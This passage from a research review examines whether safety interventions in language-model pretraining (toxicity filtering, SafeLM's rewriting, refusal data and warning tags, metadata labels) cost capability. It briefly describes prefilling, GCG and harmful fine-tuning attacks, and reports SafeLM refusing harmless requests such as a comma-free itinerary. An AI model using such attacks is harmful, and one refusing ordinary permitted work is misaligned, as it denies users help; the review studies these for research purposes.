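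Most of this degradation came from an extreme threshold. Only 0.6 percent of the documents in their C4 scored 0.5 or higher, yet the strictest filter removed 78 percent of the corpus. The two milder filters raised the loss on non-toxic pages by no more than 0.03, from 2.30, even though one removed 43 percent of the documents. On toxic pages, they raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.16 and 3.28. A mild filter mainly made the model worse at predicting toxic text, which may be acceptable to a developer who does not want the model to write any.

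The thresholds in the two studies are not directly comparable. A cut-off of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, but it would have removed only 0.6 percent of the version used by Welbl and colleagues. The word list probably explains much of the difference. Welbl and colleagues started from a C4 that the list had already cleaned, and the list alone removed 21 percent of the text in the 2023 experiments. A model trained on ordinary C4 has therefore already lost part of whatever capability toxicity filtering takes away, so a further filter may appear less harmful than it would on raw text.

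Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the output, which the 2023 experiments did not. The raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But under strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. Among continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Further reductions in the automatic score may therefore be a poor measure of how offensive a model is.

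Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The standard model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group, and filtering worsened predictions most for this text. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the usage more common among white Americans. Ordinary benchmarks contain little such text, so an average score can obscure these effects. Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering slightly weakened a toxicity detector built on the model's internal representations, which is consistent with the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues later measured.

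Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced such losses to the toxicity labels. Annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many hateful comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on these examples learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of toxicity.

The experiments tested ways to make GPT-2 less toxic after it was trained, rather than filtering its pretraining data. The methods were fine-tuning it on harmless comments, steering its word choices and selecting among its outputs. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. These results do not measure how much a pretraining filter would harm a model, but they suggest that better labels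 could reduce that harm, because part of it comes from removing text that was never toxic.

Filtering a model's output can also reduce toxicity. Welbl and colleagues had the standard model generate up to four continuations and kept the first one that a separate classifier rated harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. With harmless prompts, this reduced the chance of toxic output from 44 to 5 percent, while the strictest pretraining filter reduced it to 17 percent. Output filtering requires extra computation each time the model is used, and anyone with the model's weights could switch it off.

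### Newer corpora and larger models

Quality filtering has since also helped on modern web text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three widely used web datasets. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight benchmarks than models trained on a random sample. Both groups trained on the same number of tokens, so the random sample provides the control that the 2023 experiments lacked. The filter used a language model's quality ratings instead of the older word-based classifier.

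The benefit may not last as computing power grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes for many passes over the data. Small models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. From 330 million parameters upwards, the model trained on the full sample eventually had the lowest loss, even on clean and educational text.

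A filtered corpus is smaller, so a large model runs out of new things to learn from it sooner than from the unfiltered corpus. Mohri and colleagues even added documents with their words in random order, which still show which words occur together, and the larger models improved after enough training.

By contrast, Longpre and colleagues had more text than their models could be trained on in a single pass, so selecting the best of it helped. They tested this at only one model size, which could not show whether the advantage would persist. It may disappear only with far more computation. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of a large Common Crawl collection could become better than filtering it at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 600 million times the roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ used to train each of Longpre and colleagues' 2023 models.

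The filters removed foreign-language, repetitive and low-quality pages and did not target harmful ones. If the finding extends to harmful text, a safety filter would reduce capability somewhat at a large enough scale, because almost any page it removes contains some information. A gain measured in a small model would then mean that the filter saved compute, and the gain could disappear with a larger compute budget.

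The toxicity part of the 2023 comparison is harder to repeat on modern corpora because developers have often already removed some of the toxic text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that the makers of FineWeb and Llama 3 excluded pages from blocklisted web addresses, and that many earlier classifiers were proprietary. Longpre and colleagues could not release their models or code, and Perspective API may have changed since they used it, so an exact replication is impossible. A new test would need raw web text, an open classifier and a control that removes the same amount of text at random.

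## SafeLM: filtering, rewriting and refusal data in pretraining

Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic pages out of C4 without replacing them, and question-answering scores fell. The SafeLM team also started with a filter, but they rewrote many of the pages it flagged and turned the worst ones into lessons about refusing harmful requests. They trained models at several stages of this process, which shows how most of the additions affected capability and safety. Filtering alone improved neither. Rewriting raised the average benchmark score by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The full set of data changes roughly halved the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

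### From a flagged page to a training document

Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and handled each page according to its score. They kept pages that scored 0 in the corpus unchanged.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. The new versions were meant to keep the facts and explain why the subject needed care. Each used one of seven formats, picked at random, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast, or a conversation between a parent and a child. All seven addressed middle-school pupils, and the prompts required every sentence to be safe even out of context.

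In earlier prompts, Maini and colleagues asked for a summary of the main points, but the rewriting model often skipped important details. A revised prompt produced long texts that still left things out. They got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud and telling the model not to drop any ideas. Omissions matter for capability because the new model cannot learn a fact from a rewritten page that omits it.

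Pages that scored 4 or 5 were too toxic for this treatment, so a language model turned them into dialogues instead. In each dialogue, a user asks for something harmful based on the page, and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and suggests an alternative where there is one. These dialogues make up the RefuseWeb dataset. A further prompt converted them into short educational articles about the ethical principle involved, which make up the Moral Education dataset.

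In the last intervention, Maini and colleagues inserted a special warning token at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5 percent of each passage's length. Safe text never contained the token, so when the model gives it a high probability of coming next, the text is probably harmful. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, generates several candidate continuations at once and discards the half after which the token is most probable.

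The models had 1.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as SmolLM2, a small open model. The starting corpus, also close to SmolLM's, combined educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, programming questions from Stack Overflow, mathematical text, and synthetic textbooks and articles from Cosmopedia. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the released assistant version, lists 600 billion training tokens.

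### Capability and attack rates after each step

Maini and colleagues first tested base models by giving them the beginning of a harmful text to complete. The standard model continued the harmful text for 44 percent of these prompts, compared with 11 percent for the safety-pretrained model.

The researchers then turned each model into an assistant with the same mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples, after which all the models had low attack success rates. The differences reappeared when the assistants were fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the training data is harmless, as it is here. The table shows how often each model complied with requests from four public safety benchmarks after the GSM8K fine-tuning, and its average score on nine capability benchmarks.

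| Pretraining text | Capability average | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| Safest text only (score 0) | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rephrased pages | 43.5% | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | – | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 42.9% | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text left capability unchanged but made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it. The 5-point increase in susceptibility to misuse comes from a single pair of models, so it is weaker evidence than the 23.8-point fall from the safest-text model to the final recipe.

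The SafeLM paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain. Adding it did produce the lowest attack success rate, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 points for the earlier step of adding refusals.

Adding refusals and moral education to the rephrased corpus produced the safest model, cutting attack success by another 13.6 points, but it lowered the capability average by 0.6. If safety itself improved capability, the average should have kept rising. The results fit better with the rewritten pages being useful training text and the refusals not, although the earlier rise and this fall in capability are both small enough that they may be noise.

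In the abstract of their 2025 NeurIPS paper, Maini and colleagues report that attack success fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent with no loss on general tasks. The preprint gives the same figures. The data changes alone lowered attack success only to 20.0 percent, so the 8.4 percent figure depends on the warning tag. The capability results cover models trained with the data changes but none trained with tags, so they do not directly support the claim of no loss for the model with the lowest attack rate.

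Benchmark averages also leave out the extra computation that SafeBeam requires. With ten candidates, it needs at least ten times as much computation per token as ordinary sampling, because the model has to extend every candidate and then check for the tag. That is a large alignment tax by Leike's preferred measure, extra compute at inference.

Rewriting the data also takes compute. By the usual rules of thumb, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to generate a token, while training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on that token takes about 10 billion. Each rewritten token therefore takes more compute to produce than to train on once. Developers can spread this compute over many models by reusing the text, but a comparison at equal training compute ignores it.

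### Where the 0.7 points come from

The rephrased corpus gave the highest average, 0.7 points above raw data. The nine benchmarks did not contribute equally to this lead.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Raw data | Safest only | With rephrasing | With refusals and moral education | Rephrasing minus raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 50 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 | +3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 | +2.1 |
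| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 | +1.8 |
| MMLU | 25 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 | +1.3 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 | +0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 | +0.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 50 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | −1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | −2.2 |

The nine changes add up to 6.3 points. Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, accounts for 3.7 of them, and without it the average lead shrinks to about 0.3 points. CommonsenseQA accounts for another 2.1, although all the models scored about the same as random guessing among five options. The other seven benchmarks together contribute half a point.

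Scores rose on six benchmarks and fell on three. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of the nine would rise about one time in four.

The sampling error of the average can be estimated from the number of questions in each test. With nine benchmarks of equal weight, the standard error is

(1/9) √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the score on benchmark i and nᵢ its number of questions. The public test sets range from 500 questions in OpenBookQA to about 18,000 in TriviaQA. This gives an error of about 0.4 points for each model, and about 0.6 for the difference between two models if their errors are independent. A gap of 0.7 or more in one direction or the other would then turn up about one time in five between two equally capable models.

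The true sampling error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. Variation between random seeds would add an unknown amount of error, because Maini and colleagues give one score per recipe without error bars, and locuslab lists only one random seed for the released model.

The uncertainty also limits the claim that the safety data did not reduce capability. The model trained with all the data changes scored 0.1 points higher than the model trained on raw data, but the 95 percent range from sampling error alone runs from about −1.0 to +1.2. A loss of several points is very unlikely, but the experiment does not rule out a loss of one point.

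The largest change in the table relative to its sampling error is a 2.2-point drop on TriviaQA, which has so many questions that the standard error of the difference is only about 0.5 points. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, so the rewritten pages may have kept the main ideas but dropped names, dates and other details. Seed variation could also explain part of the drop, but the result is still a reason to doubt that rephrasing preserved all the useful knowledge in the flagged pages.

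### A baseline with little poor text left in it

The data that Maini and colleagues call raw had not been filtered for safety, but its web pages had already been filtered for educational content. They came from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the small share of FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. That filter would have removed most spam, product listings and pornography before anyone scored a page for harm. The rest of the corpus was mathematics, programming and synthetic textbooks.

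A safety filter therefore had few poor pages left to remove. If educational filtering had reduced the 200 poor pages per 1,000 in the earlier example to 20, a safety filter that caught all 20 would remove only 2 percent of the corpus. The near-identical averages of 42.8 and 42.7 are to be expected in this situation, and they do not show how the same filter would affect an ordinary crawl. The audit by Minder and colleagues suggests that it would also remove junk from such a crawl, partly by mistake.

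The harmful pages that pass an educational filter are probably better written than most harmful pages. Many may be about war, crime, medicine or politics. Removing them could have reduced capability, as the toxicity filters did in 2023, but any reduction here was too small to detect.

If the gain from rephrasing is real, it may have little to do with safety. A larger model that had learned from far more text wrote the rephrased pages as clear explanations, and rephrasing ordinary web pages without any safety aim can also raise benchmark scores. Maini and colleagues could have separated the effect of the style from that of the warnings by training a model on safe pages rewritten in the same seven formats, but they did not.

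### Starting the safety data later

Five of the SafeLM developers later returned to the same recipe in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The team again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Every model except the first began with only safe text. The team then added the rephrased pages, refusals and moral education after 20 or 60 percent of training, or not at all.

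They found no obvious loss of capability from adding the safety data earlier, and thought it might even help. They attributed this to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic text, which could happen even if the text weren't about safety. They used seven benchmarks, leaving out ARC-Easy and MMLU from the nine in the first experiment.

| Safety data added | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
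|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| After 60% of training | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

The model with safety data from the start beat the safe-only model by 1.1 points, but TriviaQA accounted for more than four fifths of that lead. On the other six benchmarks, the lead was 0.2 points. The model that received safety data after 60 percent of training scored below the one that never received any, so capability did not rise consistently with the amount of safety data.

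The abilities that improved also differed between the two experiments. On TriviaQA, the full recipe scored 1.3 points lower than safe text alone in the first experiment and 6.7 points higher in the second. On Winogrande, it scored 2.0 points higher in the first and 0.6 points lower in the second, and on GSM8K, 1.0 point lower in the first and 2.5 points higher in the second. A real effect on a particular ability should have been in the same direction both times.

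TriviaQA scores were also far lower in the second experiment, where the safe-only model answered 6.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 34.6 percent for its counterpart in the first. The models were the same size and trained on similar text, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers posed or marked the questions. If the second test partly measured whether a model gives a short answer in the expected form, training on thousands of dialogues between a user and an assistant could have raised the score without adding any knowledge.

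Sam and colleagues trained no model on unfiltered text this time, so their comparison can't show whether the whole procedure has a negative alignment tax. It can show whether the synthetic safety data helps a model that would otherwise see only safe pages.

The follow-up's safety results support the earlier result about filtering. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, and the models that received safety data after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that received it after 20 percent was the safest. SafeBeam worked best on both base and fine-tuned models when tagging began at the start of training, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

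Starting safety text earlier in pretraining also increases its total amount, and Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they varied timing and amount together. They point out that the models with the most safety text were not always the safest, so amount cannot be the whole explanation.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests, which multiple-choice benchmarks would not reveal. Maini and colleagues therefore tested their assistants on 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless questions on sensitive topics or with alarming wording. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. Safety pretraining did not appear to increase refusals, but with 300 requests, a difference of a few percentage points between two models could be sampling error.

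Sam and colleagues repeated the test with everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. With ordinary sampling, the models given safety data early complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of the replies they gave were helpful.

Outside researchers reached a less favorable conclusion. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the released SafeLM with two models of the same size and architecture that they had trained themselves. One was a standard baseline, and the other used their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, which inserts a short judgment of "safe" or "unsafe" after roughly every hundred words of pretraining text. The general score in the table averages six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as avoiding commas.

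| Model | General score | Preferred to a reference answer (Alpaca) | Helpful replies (Alpaca) | IFEval, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | 47.6% | 23.3% | 93.7% | 27.4% |
| SafeLM | 51.7% | 38.0% | 88.7% | 13.1% |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | 46.8% | 22.3% | 96.0% | 28.1% |

SafeLM was trained on six times as many tokens as the other two models, and Li and colleagues give this as the likely reason for its 4-point lead in the general score. The lead is therefore not evidence of a negative alignment tax.

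They blame SafeLM's low IFEval score on severe over-refusal. In one of their examples, a user asked for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and SafeLM declined because the style would not be "culturally appropriate". In another, it refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

These refusals are plainly mistakes, but it is less clear that the pretraining data caused them, because SafeLM and the baseline also had different post-training. The baseline was post-trained on Tulu 3, a broad dataset that includes examples of following exact formatting instructions, while SafeLM was post-trained on general conversations and safety examples. That difference alone could explain much of the gap on IFEval. On Alpaca, SafeLM gave only 5 percentage points fewer helpful replies than the baseline, or about 15 out of 300, and the judge preferred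 SafeLM's answers to the reference answers more often than it preferred the baseline's answers to them.

When Maini and colleagues kept post-training almost identical, they found no such increase in refusals. The released assistant's over-refusal is a real fault, but it probably comes more from post-training than from the rewritten web pages. Giving the raw-data model SafeLM's post-training and testing it on the same requests would settle whether this is right.

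### How the released model held up under attack

Li and colleagues also tried to break SafeLM's safeguards. SafeLM, the standard baseline and the model trained with safety reflections all refused nearly every direct harmful request. The researchers then tried two kinds of attack that don't change the model's weights. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In a GCG attack, a program searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply when added after the request. SafeLM and the baseline were both highly vulnerable to these attacks, while the model trained with safety reflections was much less vulnerable.

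Fine-tuning on harmful examples had a similar effect. Attack success rose above 75 percent for both SafeLM and the baseline, and it stayed above 60 percent when SafeLM used SafeBeam. This is a much tougher test than the mathematics fine-tuning in the original experiments. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they helped it in the fine-tuning tests by changing the prompt format to remind the model to check itself and by mixing in a small number of the method's own training examples. Without these two changes, attack success against the rival method after harmful fine-tuning was 79.5 percent.

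To find out why filtering and rewriting leave such weaknesses, they trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on text about invented drugs that cause invented health outcomes. They counted it as safe to say what a drug does, even if the effect is bad, because patients need to know about side effects, but as harmful to name a drug that would cause a given injury.

When the researchers removed every harmful statement, the model could still infer many of the harmful answers by reversing the safe ones. A prefilling attack succeeded 30.6 percent of the time, and 43.2 percent of harmful requests succeeded after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them gave higher success rates, 43.0 and 62.0 percent respectively. A reader warned that a drug causes heart failure still learns which drug to use. SafeLM's rephrased pages may retain dangerous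 knowledge in the same way, although they lowered attack success in the real corpus.

Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Some of the loss came from harmless questions about side effects, which the filtered text no longer covered. A real medical assistant would lose accuracy in the same way if its developers deleted every page about overdoses from its training data. Thorough filtering greatly reduces capability when the harmful and useful versions of a fact are this similar.

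Safety Reflection Pretraining offers a better-matched comparison than SafeLM because its baseline used the same source text and the same number of tokens. The method adds judgments about safety to the documents but otherwise leaves them unchanged. The model's general score was 0.8 points below the baseline's, roughly one standard error for an average over six benchmarks of this kind. It scored 0.7 points higher than the baseline on IFEval and 2.3 points higher on helpfulness, but on tests of this size those differences could also be sampling error. Without any improvement in the underlying text, the model became considerably safer under attack, but its score for knowledge and common sense did not rise.

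## Control experiments that separate safety from better data

SafeLM's average score rose by 0.7 points when a language model rewrote the flagged pages, but the rewriting changed their prose as well as their safety. Other researchers have rewritten web text without trying to make it safer, and most of their gains are much larger. A second group of studies adds only labels and leaves the documents unchanged, so better text cannot explain any gain.

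### Rewriting web pages for quality

Pratyush Maini worked on rewriting before leading the SafeLM project. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open language model, to paraphrase pages from C4 in a chosen style, such as that of Wikipedia or a question-and-answer conversation. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, mixing original pages and their question-and-answer paraphrases in equal parts. This mix led to an average score of 49.4 percent on eight zero-shot tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4 percent for a model trained on the original pages alone. A model trained with twice the supply of original pages did no better, scoring 47.3 percent.

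Later projects reported larger gains. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, rewrote web pages in many formats and styles. It then used a mix of 40 percent rewritten text and 60 percent text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared a dozen ways of rewriting and used four of them to build FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens. *It's All Training* describes SYNTH, which contains no crawled web text. Its almost 80 billion tokens, mostly questions, reasoning and answers, were generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

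| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Baseline corpus | Baseline score | Score with rewritten or synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rephrasing the Web* | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | C4 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 180 billion | RedPajama | 56.6 | 63.7 |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | DCLM | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| *It's All Training* | 0.6 billion | 158 billion | FineWiki | 26.1 | 42.2 |

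Each study used its own benchmarks and scoring, so scores in different rows are not comparable. The choice of baseline also inflates two of the gains. DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection from DCLM, a strictly filtered web corpus, while its baseline model trained only on lightly filtered pages, so the 7.1-point lead includes the effect of choosing better pages.

SYNTH's 16-point lead depends even more on the test. The FineWiki model gave no valid multiple-choice answers until its developers fine-tuned it on conversations and exam questions, and it still scored about as well as guessing, whereas SYNTH already contains multiple-choice questions. Niklaus and colleagues trained their own models on existing corpora and put solved examples in the test prompts. In their tests, SYNTH scored 10.0, below DCLM at 13.8 and the most educational pages of FineWeb at 11.8.

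Rewritten text also seems to work better as a supplement than as a replacement. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text from many sources. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on raw Common Crawl. Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Synthetic textbooks alone gave clearly worse results than web text.

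These comparisons mostly ignore the compute used for rewriting. Generating the paraphrases for *Rephrasing the Web* took about 25,000 GPU-hours, roughly four times as many as training one of the models. *RePro* (2025) includes a fairer test, in which a 1-billion-parameter baseline received as much compute as rewriting and training combined. The baseline used the extra compute to make four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of the original text. The model trained with rewritten text still scored higher in all five task categories, so extra compute does not explain that gain.

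### Why rewriting raises scores

DatologyAI tested possible causes one at a time, using models with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. One possible cause is that rewritten text contains more facts per token. A model trained on half web text and half plain summaries of that text averaged 46.7, compared with 45.5 for a model trained on the same web text twice. But a model trained on 20 billion tokens of unrepeated web text scored 46.2, so more than half of the benefit from summaries may come from avoiding repetition.

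Style had a smaller effect. Raising the share of naturally conversational pages from under 4 to 50 percent increased the few-shot average from 43.2 to 44.1. Nobody rewrote these pages, so the gain came from choosing pages closer in form to the test questions.

The test most relevant to SafeLM compared two models that shared the same high-quality half of their training text. The other half was low-quality web pages for one model and rewritten versions of such pages for the other. The model trained on rewritten pages had an average score of 48.6, compared with 45.6 for the other. The rewriting had no safety aim, and its gain of 3.0 points was about four times SafeLM's. However, the two projects used different benchmarks, and SafeLM started from better pages.

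*From Data to Device* (2026) supports this result with German text. An 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 84 billion tokens of pages with little educational value as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the rewritten text matched models trained on pages that were better to begin with, and clearly beat one trained on low-quality pages. The rewriting also shortened the text to 73 billion tokens, probably by dropping repetition and chatty passages.

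A rewriting model could also add knowledge to the training text, but two experiments suggest that this is not the main cause of the improvement. DatologyAI compared four rewriting models and got the best training text from OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest benchmark scores of the four. Niklaus and colleagues found that a model scored 15.3 when a 1-billion-parameter model rewrote its training text and 14.8 when a 27-billion-parameter model did. If the improvement came mainly from the rewriter's knowledge, the larger rewriter should have helped more. But even the small rewriter was trained on far more text than the models trained on its output, so it may still have passed on some knowledge.

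The format of rewritten text matters more than polished prose. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on an even mix of rewritten text and the educational pages it came from. Training on the original pages alone gave a score of 11.8, compared with 13.1 when the rewrites were in the style of Wikipedia and 14.8 when they were tables. For the tables, the researchers also prompted for a question and answer about each one, which resembles what many benchmarks require.

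The individual scores suggest how much this resemblance contributes. With a better rewriting model, the table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to an average over twelve benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for an everyday scene, the same format scored 7.7, below DCLM's 9.3. Niklaus and colleagues therefore warn against confusing better data with data that matches the form of the benchmarks. Such a match may also explain part of SafeLM's small gain.

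Rewriting can also help a model predict ordinary web text, which doesn't depend on test formats. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter baseline model with repeated passes over 200 million tokens from DCLM. Adding up to 32 paraphrases of each document lowered loss on unseen DCLM text from 3.55 to 3.41. The baseline would have needed about 1.5 times as much real text to reach the same loss.

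That experiment kept real text scarce. In *Rephrasing the Web*, where C4 was plentiful, adding paraphrases made models slightly worse at predicting C4. Paraphrases therefore seem to help models predict ordinary text mainly when the alternative is training on the same documents again.

### Lower toxicity as a by-product

Training data designed for quality can also reduce harmful output. In 2023 Microsoft researchers trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic textbooks, and it matched much larger models on benchmarks. The researchers also reported that it produced less toxic output, though still some, than comparable models trained on web data, and attributed the reduction to the absence of such data. But textbooks differ from web pages in topic, style and accuracy as well as toxicity, so this comparison can't identify which difference improved the benchmark scores.

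SYNTH has a similar combination of properties. However, its safety scores only matched FineWiki's, while the model trained on it did much better on benchmarks than the one trained on FineWiki. This suggests that SYNTH's advantage came from something other than safety.

SYNTH did include some content that teaches caution, though. About 20 percent of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because they are absurd or ambiguous or have no positive answer. The developers included them so that models would not learn to answer everything confidently. They later asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were missing from its source articles, and it declined to answer 67 percent of the time. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined 7 percent of the time.

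OLMoE probably contained more knowledge of these subjects, since 81 percent of its checkable facts were correct when it answered, compared with 62 percent for the SYNTH model. The result concerns caution about facts. The developers did not test whether their models comply with harmful requests. A corpus's high safety scores are weak evidence of whether they do, since SafeLM's model became easier to misuse when it was trained on only the safest pages.

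The rewriting model's training can also affect safety. In *Rephrasing the Web*, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 34.1 to 40.6. This increase accounts for about two fifths of the total gain on the eight general tests. Maini and Seto's team suggests that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions while paraphrasing, without being instructed to.

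Assistants may also refuse to paraphrase harmful text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had to fine-tune a Llama model before it would rewrite unsafe passages. Researchers who rewrite a corpus purely for quality may therefore make it safer by accident. They would need to measure how much harmful material remains before using the rewritten corpus as a control for safety.

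### Keeping the documents and changing the labels

Labelling avoids this problem because every model trains on the same documents. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested several ways of building human preferences into pretraining. The most successful was conditional training. An automatic scorer, such as a toxicity classifier, rates each piece of text, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learns from toxic text but associates it with the bad marker. When someone uses the model, the prompt begins with the good marker.

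Conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, and performance on other tasks stayed about the same as with ordinary pretraining. This counts as no detectable loss of capability rather than a negative alignment tax.

Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia added toxicity annotations to pretraining documents in the same year. They tested raw toxicity scores and instructions that described the text as toxic or non-toxic. The instructions worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61 percent while accuracy on five benchmarks held steady. Scores for detecting biased text also rose by 1.3 percent. The toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tested had made models worse at recognising toxic text, so labelling toxic text appears to avoid one of the drawbacks of removing it.

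In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) improved model capability using labels that were not about safety. Their method, MeCo, puts the source website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model receives the address as input but is not trained to predict it. The researchers leave the addresses out for the last 10 percent of training so that the model learns to work without them.

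The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, with no address in the test prompt. The largest model trained on 80 billion tokens and the others on 160 billion.

| Parameters | Corpus | Standard training | With website addresses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
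| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |

Any one of these gains could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and used up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between two averages if their errors are independent. They estimated the variation between runs at 0.1 points, but the three runs they compared shared the first 90 percent of training, so the true figure is probably higher. All six differences are positive, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. If the labels had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

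The labels did not need to mean anything. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every page from a site, the main 1.6-billion-parameter model's average stayed at 56.7. Marking which pages came from the same site was enough. The experiments do not show whether this works because the model learns to give more weight to useful sources, or simply because it forms a better-organised representation of the corpus, though either may be true.

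MeCo also made harmful output easier to reduce. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model, with and without the Wikipedia address as a prompt, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. The MeCo model prompted with the address was several times less likely to produce toxic text than the standard model without it. The address also reduced toxicity in the standard model, but by less.

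The capability gain in the table appears without a web address in the prompt, but this reduction in toxicity requires one. A user can also choose an address that lowers performance. In a zero-shot test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent without an address, 60.9 percent when the prompt named a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it named the forum 4chan.

MeCo shows that one change to pretraining can improve capability and allow safer output even when the documents stay the same. It also suggests a control for studies that use safety labels, such as SafeLM, which tags unsafe text. Researchers could train a second model with meaningless labels that divide the text into the same groups. If its benchmark scores rose by the same amount, the gain would come from the grouping rather than from the labels' reference to safety.

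### A two-by-two test of safety and rewriting

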